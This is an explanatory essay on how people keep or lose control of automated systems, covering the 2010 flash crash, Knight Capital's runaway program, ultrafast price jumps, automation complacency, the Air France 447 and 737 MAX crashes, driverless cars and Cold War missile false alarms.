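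Algorithms traded 92% of US stock volume in 2019, according to a figure cited in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025). The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* cites figures from 2022 that include a lower estimate of 60–73% for US shares, along with 40–50% for European shares and more than 70% for futures. High-frequency trading, which is only part of algorithmic trading, made up between 26% and 61% of US stock volume from 2006 to 2018, depending on the year and the definition. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts its share at just over half.

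These percentages overstate how much machines decide. A pension fund manager may decide to sell a million shares and use a program to split the sale into small orders. *Retail Trading Insights*, from the US exchange operator MEMX, estimates that individual investors account for 30–37% of daily volume. People still handle many large orders. According to Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. Equity Program Trading Market Trends*, US fund managers sent only 46% of their trades in baskets of stocks through electronic channels in 2024.

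### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the most famous of these events in a joint report that September. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day, and by mid-afternoon the main share indices were down more than 4%.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-Minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. An earlier sale of this size had taken the company more than five hours, because its traders placed some orders by hand and used programs that took price and time into account. This time it used a program whose only rule was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume at whatever price it could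 get, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, but they rarely hold large positions for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold heavily. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Few other buyers were left, so the high-frequency traders began passing contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

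This trading counted as volume, so it made the selling program sell more. Suppose two firms pass the same 100 contracts back and forth 50 times in a minute. They create 5,000 contracts of volume, so under the 9% rule the program sells another 450 in the next minute, even though no new buyers have appeared.

At 2:45:28 the price fell by 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second, according to US Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange. The fall triggered Stop Logic, a safeguard that automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The regulators' slides (SEC, 2010) date the rebound from this pause. Buyers might have returned without it, but the market had been falling for four minutes and reversed within seconds of the pause.

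Individual stocks had no such pause, and their crisis was just beginning. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved so sharply, and staff had to decide whether the data were real and whether to resume trading. Some firms withdrew altogether. The order books then held little except placeholder orders at absurd prices that nobody had expected to be filled. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less and others at $100,000 a share. By 3:00 most prices had returned to sensible levels.

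### The dispute over the cause

In a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME Group rejected the emphasis on the fund, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. The second figure is weak evidence that the fund mattered little, because the program's rule kept its share near 9% however much damage it did.

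*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) summarises a stronger objection from the market-data firm Nanex. Nanex found that the program waited for buyers to accept its price instead of forcing the price down, and that it made most of its sales after the market had hit bottom. The regulators' figures partly support this, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause. Nanex instead blamed floods of quotes and delays in price data, which it thought had created a feedback loop.

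High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle presents results from a study of the trading records conducted with Andrei Kirilenko and others. They concluded that the fast traders held too few contracts to have caused the crash or prevented it. These traders slowed the fall at first by buying, then made it worse by selling. Kyle also thinks their rapid trading among themselves probably increased the fund's effect on the price by making its selling program run faster.

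In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton had already concluded that there was no single culprit, and his *Crash Cart* (2010) calls the markets "skittish all day".

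The accounts differ on what started the fall, but the regulators, Kyle and Nanex all describe feedback between automated systems. The crash therefore fits Sandberg's second way of losing control, in which the parts do what their designers intended but behave badly together. People also contributed by choosing a program that traded without regard to price on a day when traders were nervous.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

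On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about 10% of US share trading, lost control of its own program while its staff watched. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July Knight began installing new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work.

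The missed server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was filled.

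Knight could have caught the fault before trading began. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in one account, but the account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the cause while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had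 been working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

By the time Knight stopped the system, it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and sold short another $3.15 billion, meaning it sold stock it did not own. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked that limit to any automatic block. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in the first second.

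Getting out of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, and the SEC later fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight's staff noticed the positions but could not diagnose the fault, and nobody had decided in advance that they should disconnect first and investigate later. Their confusion cost the firm far more because the program traded so quickly. Slow human reflexes explain little of the loss, since anyone who knew which system to disconnect could have done so in far less than 45 minutes.

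### Price jumps that last less than 1.5 seconds

Some market events are too short for even a well-prepared person to react to. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted cases where a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, which Laly (2019), in *HFTs and Flash Events*, calculates is about 15 per trading day. Two of the jumps they illustrate lasted 25 milliseconds each.

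Price changes over longer periods tend to follow a power law, in which each doubling in size makes a change rarer by a constant factor. Johnson and colleagues found that jumps lasting more than a second fitted this pattern well, but the fit quickly broke down as they included shorter ones. The breakdown appeared at about 0.65 seconds for crashes and 0.95 seconds for upward spikes. They compare the first figure with the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that the king is in trouble. They interpret the breakdown as a shift from a market where people and machines set prices together to an "all-machine phase" below about one second.

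Their model explains why machines might produce more jumps. Each trader uses a strategy that responds to the last m price movements, and the model has 2^(m+1) distinct strategies for N traders. The key quantity is

η = 2^(m+1) ÷ N

Very fast programs must be simple, so m, the amount of price history they use, is small. With 100 traders and m = 3, there are only 16 strategies, and η, the ratio of strategies to traders, is 0.16. About six traders share each strategy, so they often buy or sell together and the price jumps. With m = 9, there are 1,024 strategies, η is about 10, and traders seldom share a strategy. When η is below 1, the typical price swing grows in proportion to the number of traders, N, so quadrupling N quadruples the swing. When η is well above 1, the swing grows roughly with the square root of N, so quadrupling N only about doubles it.

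The model shows how crowding could cause such jumps, but Johnson and colleagues did not know who had traded, and they acknowledge that other explanations may fit. The published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013), also reports a correlation between the jumps and the 2008 financial collapse. The correlation does not show that the jumps contributed to the collapse, because a crisis can itself make jumps more likely by leading traders to withdraw their offers.

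### Market rules, large orders and thin order books

Golub and colleagues proposed a more ordinary cause, a gap in a trading rule. US stocks trade on many exchanges at once, and the rule requires traders to take the best price on any exchange before accepting a worse one. However, it protects only the best price on each exchange. Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $50.00. The next buyer on A bids $49.00, while buyers on B want 5,000 shares at $49.99. After filling both $50.00 bids, a seller may sell the rest on A at $49.00, and the price there falls 2% although better bids remain on B.

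An intermarket sweep order lets a trader do this all at once. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 jumps from four volatile months and traced 68% to sweep orders and another 5% to exchanges' automatic routing under the same rule. They could not classify the rest. They blame the rule and the division of trading among many exchanges. They also suspect that high-frequency traders sent most of the sweep orders, because ordinary investors cannot use them. The effects on other traders lasted longer than 1.5 seconds. In the minute after a jump, the average spread across the market rose from 0.24% to 0.58% of the share price, which made trading more expensive.

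Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested whether the jumps required many programs reacting to one another. They found 5,529 jumps in large US stocks in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, one market order moved the price by at least 0.5%, and in over 40% a single order moved it by the full 0.8%. A person could have sent such an order, which undermines the argument that such short jumps must come from feedback among algorithms. However, the study does not show that people sent these orders, and its data recorded times only to the nearest second.

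Henrichs and colleagues extended the analysis to 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two later years. They counted 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came on one day, 28 January 2021, which had 492 jumps, 444 of them in American Airlines. That week, many traders who had bet against certain stocks were rushing to buy them back. Without that day, the 2021 total is 969, still 84% higher than in 2014. Two years of data are too few to establish a trend, and the lists of stocks partly differed.

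Spreads usually widened before a price jump, and most jumps came just after the official opening or close of trading, when liquidity is changing quickly. Henrichs and colleagues therefore think that cancelled offers leave gaps in the order book and a market order then makes the price jump across them. They conclude that the mix of people and machines in the market does not matter. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they had neither the traders' identities nor the full order books.

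The evidence that thin liquidity and large orders cause the price jumps is stronger than the evidence for a distinct machine phase. Under either explanation, the jumps happen too fast for anyone to interrupt. Even a 25-millisecond crash caused by one trader's careless order is over before anyone can react. People can only set limits beforehand or repair the damage afterwards.

### Pauses, cancelled trades and deliberate delays

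After the 2010 crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in any S&P 500 stock that moved by 10% within five minutes. The pause lasted five minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing this rule with price bands, which block trades too far from a stock's recent average price. Trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds. A separate rule halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again if it falls by 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

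Futures exchanges use shorter pauses. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* pauses trading for only seconds when a price moves too many steps within a set time. Traders can enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, which gives the order book time to refill. Nobody can investigate a crash in that time, and most of the traders who respond to the pause are probably programs.

Later shocks showed the limits of these rules. On 24 August 2015, the price bands caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 US stocks and funds. Many of the funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not price a fund while some of those shares were paused. After the first crash, CME Group (2010) had asked for uniform pauses across markets to avoid such mismatches.

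In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused stock trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day if the fall reached 7%. It closed the market twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, as investors rushed to sell before the next halt. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

The US market-wide circuit breaker worked better in March 2020, when it halted trading four times as the pandemic spread and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. The S&P 500 still closed 12% lower on 16 March, but investors had good reason to sell, and a circuit breaker is meant only to give them time to think.

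Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as they did with nearly 21,000 after the 2010 crash. Knight got less relief because rules written since then allowed exchanges to cancel only extreme trades. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in just six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight bore the rest of its loss. Cancelling more would have helped Knight but taken shares and profits from people who had traded with it in good faith.

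Another remedy is to slow orders down. In 2016 the US exchange IEX put a 38-mile coil of optical fibre between its traders and its computer, which delays each order by 350 microseconds. The delay reduces the advantage of the fastest firms, but it is too short to let people step in, since even the simplest human reaction takes more than 500 times as long. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, warns that nobody knows how such delays affect the market as a whole. He gives an example from half a second of trading in one stock, when batches of late price reports came just before sudden price changes, possibly because programs that relied on those reports mistook each batch for a burst of new activity.

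### What people lost and what they kept

Judged by the five questions, people have repeatedly lost control of financial markets, but only briefly. They did worst at noticing these losses. People saw the 2010 crash within minutes, but the ultrafast jumps had been happening since at least 2006 and became widely known only in late 2010, after Nanex searched the records. The damage from these jumps was usually small. Most affected one stock, and Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter had almost fully reversed after a single trade.

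Stopping trading worked for the E-Mini because the halt had been automated beforehand. Knight relied on its staff to work out what to do, and they failed to stop its trading for 45 minutes. People can also close a whole market, as they did when US stock exchanges shut for two days in October 2012 because of Hurricane Sandy.

Nobody has recently tried to run a large stock market by hand, and people could not match orders at today's volume. Taking the task back from computers would mean slower trading and much less of it, and no one knows what that would cost.

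People have repeatedly changed how the markets operate. They introduced trading pauses for single stocks, replaced them with price bands, approved a deliberate delay and, in China, abolished a bad rule within days. These changes have partly worked, as the bands now block most trades at absurd prices during normal hours. But about a dozen small price jumps a day still occurred in US stocks in 2017, according to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*.

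The control that some people lost mostly passed to other people rather than to the trading programs. Golub and colleagues cite an estimate that fast traders earn more than $233 million a year at the expense of slower ones. Within a week of the loss its program caused, Knight's shareholders gave up about 70% of the company to a group of investors who put in $400 million to keep it in business.

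## People who supervise machines in aircraft, cars and missile-warning centres

When Knight Capital's program failed, its staff had to take over without a plan. Pilots, safety drivers and missile-warning officers have plans for taking over, and their employers make them formally responsible for following those plans. Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why having a plan and someone responsible for it is often not enough.

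### Rarer emergencies and less practice

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from cockpits. Designers often regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent several years only watching may control the process like a beginner. The plant is also probably behaving abnormally when the operator takes over, so the operator can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy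 correction.

Supervisors also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds must decide with very little information.

Bainbridge also cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If engineers installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than people, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

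Greater reliability makes these problems worse. If a pilot flies 800 hours a year and the automation unexpectedly hands back control once every 1,000 hours, the pilot has to take over about every 15 months. If engineers make the system a hundred times as reliable, the average wait becomes 125 years, and most pilots will retire without ever having had to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

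### Complacency in the laboratory

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this problem in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right, appears when people also have manual tasks competing for their attention.

In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught only about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all of them. Much apparent laziness may therefore be a sensible use of limited attention, since checking a steady machine takes time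 away from tasks that need it more.

Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Volunteers without a computer aid responded to 97% of important events, while those with an aid responded to 59% of the events it missed. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, although their other instruments were accurate and contradicted it. The volunteers were students, but Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts too.

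### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Laboratory experiments last hours, so they show lapses of attention better than lasting loss of skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

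The share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Other things may have changed besides the doctors' skill. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences. The centre with the highest detection rate before AI also had the largest drop, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before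 it arrived. Either the AI made up for only part of a real loss of skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, and chance could easily explain the difference. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss after it was removed. The result for inexperienced doctors is weak because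 three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline over three years. The study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. Skill loss in medicine is therefore plausible but not yet established, and three months may be too short to detect the generational loss that Bainbridge feared.

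### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had left two co-pilots in charge while he rested. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from recorders that searchers brought up from the seabed 23 months later.

At 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected after the computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. One speed display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The aircraft was still flying normally, and its remaining control software would have kept it almost level with only light corrections to the wings. The co-pilot at the controls instead made large side-to-side movements and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds.

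Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds. He was right, and the crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither co-pilot called for it. The computers had rejected the speed readings, but the messages on the screens listed only the consequences. The list changed rapidly, and the other co-pilot read it aloud while the aircraft climbed.

At 2:10:51 a continuous stall warning began. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The co-pilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick, which raises the nose. Neither man mentioned the warning, which lasted 54 seconds. Within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, all the speed displays were correct again, so the original fault had gone, but the aircraft was now stalling.

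When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the stall warning had just stopped or was about to. The software ignored the sensors that measured the angle of the airflow whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning went silent in the worst part of the stall. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again, until he pulled back. The warning therefore discouraged the one action that could have helped, although the BEA thinks it was probably already too late. The aircraft hit the ocean at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

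The co-pilots had never practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude in an aircraft. They had rehearsed the airspeed fault in a simulator, but they knew it was coming, so the exercise could not prepare them for the shock. The BEA also found that other crews with the same fault had tended to dismiss stall warnings as false. In Wiener's comparison, this was ataxia rather than paralysis, because the controls worked and the crew had full authority over them but never understood what the aircraft was doing.

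### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down while pilots were trying to keep it up. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose if the wings met the air at too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps up. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured this angle. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight manual and the pilots' training.

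On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Bali fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a sensor whose readings were 21 degrees off, and their test missed the error. That evening the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down in flight until the crew switched off the motor that tilts the tail. They landed safely in Jakarta, but their report did not mention that they had switched the motor off.

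A new crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning with 189 people aboard. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes, so the crew knew within seconds that something was wrong, but these signs pointed to an airspeed fault. The first officer needed more than a minute to find the checklist for that fault, while air traffic controllers kept giving him new headings.

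Meanwhile MCAS was pushing the nose down for several seconds at a time. The captain countered it 21 times in a little over five minutes, using a switch on the control wheel, then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer pressed the switch too briefly to undo each push. He pulled on the column with a force of up to 93 pounds, but the aircraft dived into the sea 66 seconds after the captain's request, killing everyone aboard.

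The crew could reach the switches that had saved the previous flight, but nobody had told them that MCAS existed, and they did not connect the symptoms with the checklist that would have led them to the switches.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines what a faulty sensor could do and how to respond, but this did not prevent a second crash. When a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX on 10 March 2019, the pilots did turn off the motor. However, the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on to help move it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crash killed all 157 people aboard.

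Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises their conclusion that Boeing set off the chain of events but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former US accident investigator quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), blamed Boeing's unsafe design and the US regulator's failure to catch it. In both crashes, the pilots lost control because of a choice people at Boeing had made years earlier, though nobody there wanted the result.

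Regulators outside the cockpit could still act, and within days of the second crash they had grounded the 737 MAX around the world. In the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never pushes the nose down so hard that pilots can't counter it by pulling back on the control column.

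### Fewer accidents, and the cost of stepping in

Flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, the rate was one in 13.7 million, a 39-fold improvement. Better engines, weather radar and crew training also contributed, so the improvement does not measure the effect of automation alone.

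This record is compatible with Bainbridge's argument. Suppose practised crews face 1,000 emergencies a year and mishandle 2% of them, causing 20 accidents. Suppose automation then cuts the emergencies to 50, but crews are out of practice and mishandle 10% of them. Accidents fall from 20 to five, even though crews are five times as likely to mishandle each emergency.

People can also make a reliable system worse by stepping in when nothing is wrong. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone. Working together tended to hurt performance when the AI was better alone and to improve it when the person was. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In another, people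 who were better than the AI at identifying birds did better still with its help.

Part of the reason is that when a machine is rarely wrong, its supervisor can add more errors than they correct. Suppose a machine makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. If its supervisor corrects 90 of those errors but also overrules 1% of the correct decisions, the supervisor adds 999 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to 1,009. Such a supervisor is worth having only if a wrongful override does much less harm than an error by the machine, as when the override only delays a payment.

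### Driverless cars

Complacency contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had hired a safety driver to intervene in such a case, but the driver, who had travelled the same route 73 times in automated mode, was looking at a phone. Each car had earlier carried a second person who could have checked on the driver, but Uber had ended that practice.

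Waymo's robotaxis have no safety driver. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, in the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. The comparison depends on how well Waymo matched the roads and conditions, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by poor matching alone.

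Waymo still uses remote staff to answer questions from its cars when a situation is unclear, though the staff do not steer. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent so many precautionary requests for confirmation at once that the small staff fell behind, and some cars stood still and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

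Authorities can also restrict a whole fleet. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later, Fortune reported, the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

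The ban is strong evidence that people have kept control of this technology. No authority could take every careless human driver off the freeways in a day. But cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, and officials reacted only after several had done so. A car is also easier to stop than an aircraft. Bainbridge distinguished machines that people can simply shut down from those, such as an aircraft in flight, that someone must first stabilise. Because the ban meant only some lost business for Waymo and some lost time for passengers, California could reasonably act before anyone was injured.

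### Minutes to judge a missile warning

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Satellites can detect the heat of a launch within about a minute, but officers then have to judge whether the signal is real and brief the country's leader. A leader who wants to fire land-based missiles before the enemy's warheads destroy them also has to leave time for the orders to reach the crews. If detection takes one minute, assessment and briefing take eight, and sending and carrying out the orders takes another eight, a 30-minute flight leaves 13 minutes to decide and a 12-minute flight leaves none.

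The time leaders have to respond to a missile attack depends heavily on policy as well as on the missiles' flight time. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait to respond. Leaders must decide within minutes only if they want to keep the option of launching before the warheads land.

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the US warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, and at other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and within about six minutes they concluded that there was no attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system.

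On 3 June 1980, screens at the headquarters of the US bomber force showed two incoming missiles, then about 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers differed between command posts, and the sensors showed no missiles. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced both false alarms to a failed 46-cent chip in a communications computer. The computer constantly sent test messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The military then changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack reports.

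On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Ground radar could not yet have detected real missiles, so Petrov had no independent way to check the warning. He reported a false alarm anyway. He later said that he did not expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles and that he distrusted the new system. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

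The American officers could overrule the computers because they had a separate source of evidence and a few minutes to check it. Petrov also had a few minutes but no separate evidence. However, he had technical knowledge of the system, having helped write its instructions, and a reason to doubt the alarm. None of the three alarms came during a crisis in which officers expected an attack at any moment, although relations were very tense in 1983. Officers in such a crisis might be more likely to believe the same warning.

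Three safe outcomes are also too few to show that the risk of a launch was low. Even if the risk had been 63% each time, there would have been about a 5% chance of three safe outcomes, since (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05. The details of what the officers checked are much better grounds for confidence than the number of safe outcomes.

### Perimeter and promises of human control

Soviet leaders also worried that a first strike would kill everyone who could order a response, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it was supposed to work. In a crisis, leaders could switch it on in advance. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the high command failed, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over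 the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet planners considered making Perimeter, their nuclear retaliation system, fully automatic but, by Hoffman's account, rejected the idea. The system may even have reduced the danger of a mistaken launch, because leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Yet the officers in its bunker would have had little information beyond the machine's signals, and their superiors might already have given permission to launch. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. It is not publicly known how much of it is automatic today.

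In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Russia had made no matching pledge by then.

The promises are political statements that no inspector can check. The American and Chinese promise is also narrower, because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president with six minutes and a single assessment from an AI system would satisfy its wording, but in practice could do little more than accept the assessment or risk rejecting it. The officers of 1979 and 1980 were better placed because they could telephone the radar stations.

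### Supervision in name only

The five questions often have different answers for the people at the controls and the institutions behind them. The Air France and Lion Air crews did not recognise the problem in time, and the Ethiopian crew recognised it but could not stop it. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators could recognise and fix problems, but slowly. Air France had already begun replacing the type of speed probe that iced over on flight 447, but it modified the first aircraft only on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. Regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash.

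People can take the task back in some of these fields. Pilots can still fly by hand, and cities would manage without robotaxis. But nobody could detect a missile launch on the far side of the world without satellites and computers, so people can keep control there only by checking one machine against another and refusing to act on a doubtful warning. Redirecting the machines has worked best. People changed the goals and rules for MCAS, the American test messages and Waymo's routes, and the machines then behaved differently.

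A supervisor's title can mislead about who gained control and who lost it. Uber chose the software, the staffing and the route, while the safety driver had a few seconds to brake. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A person with a duty to intervene may take the blame for a system that others designed, even when the job requires a kind of attention that experiments show people cannot sustain.

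Planted faults can show whether the people supervising a system are noticing its faults. Airports routinely insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and record how many the screeners find. But Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a machine if engineers stage its failures too often.

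## Computers in the hands of governments and platforms

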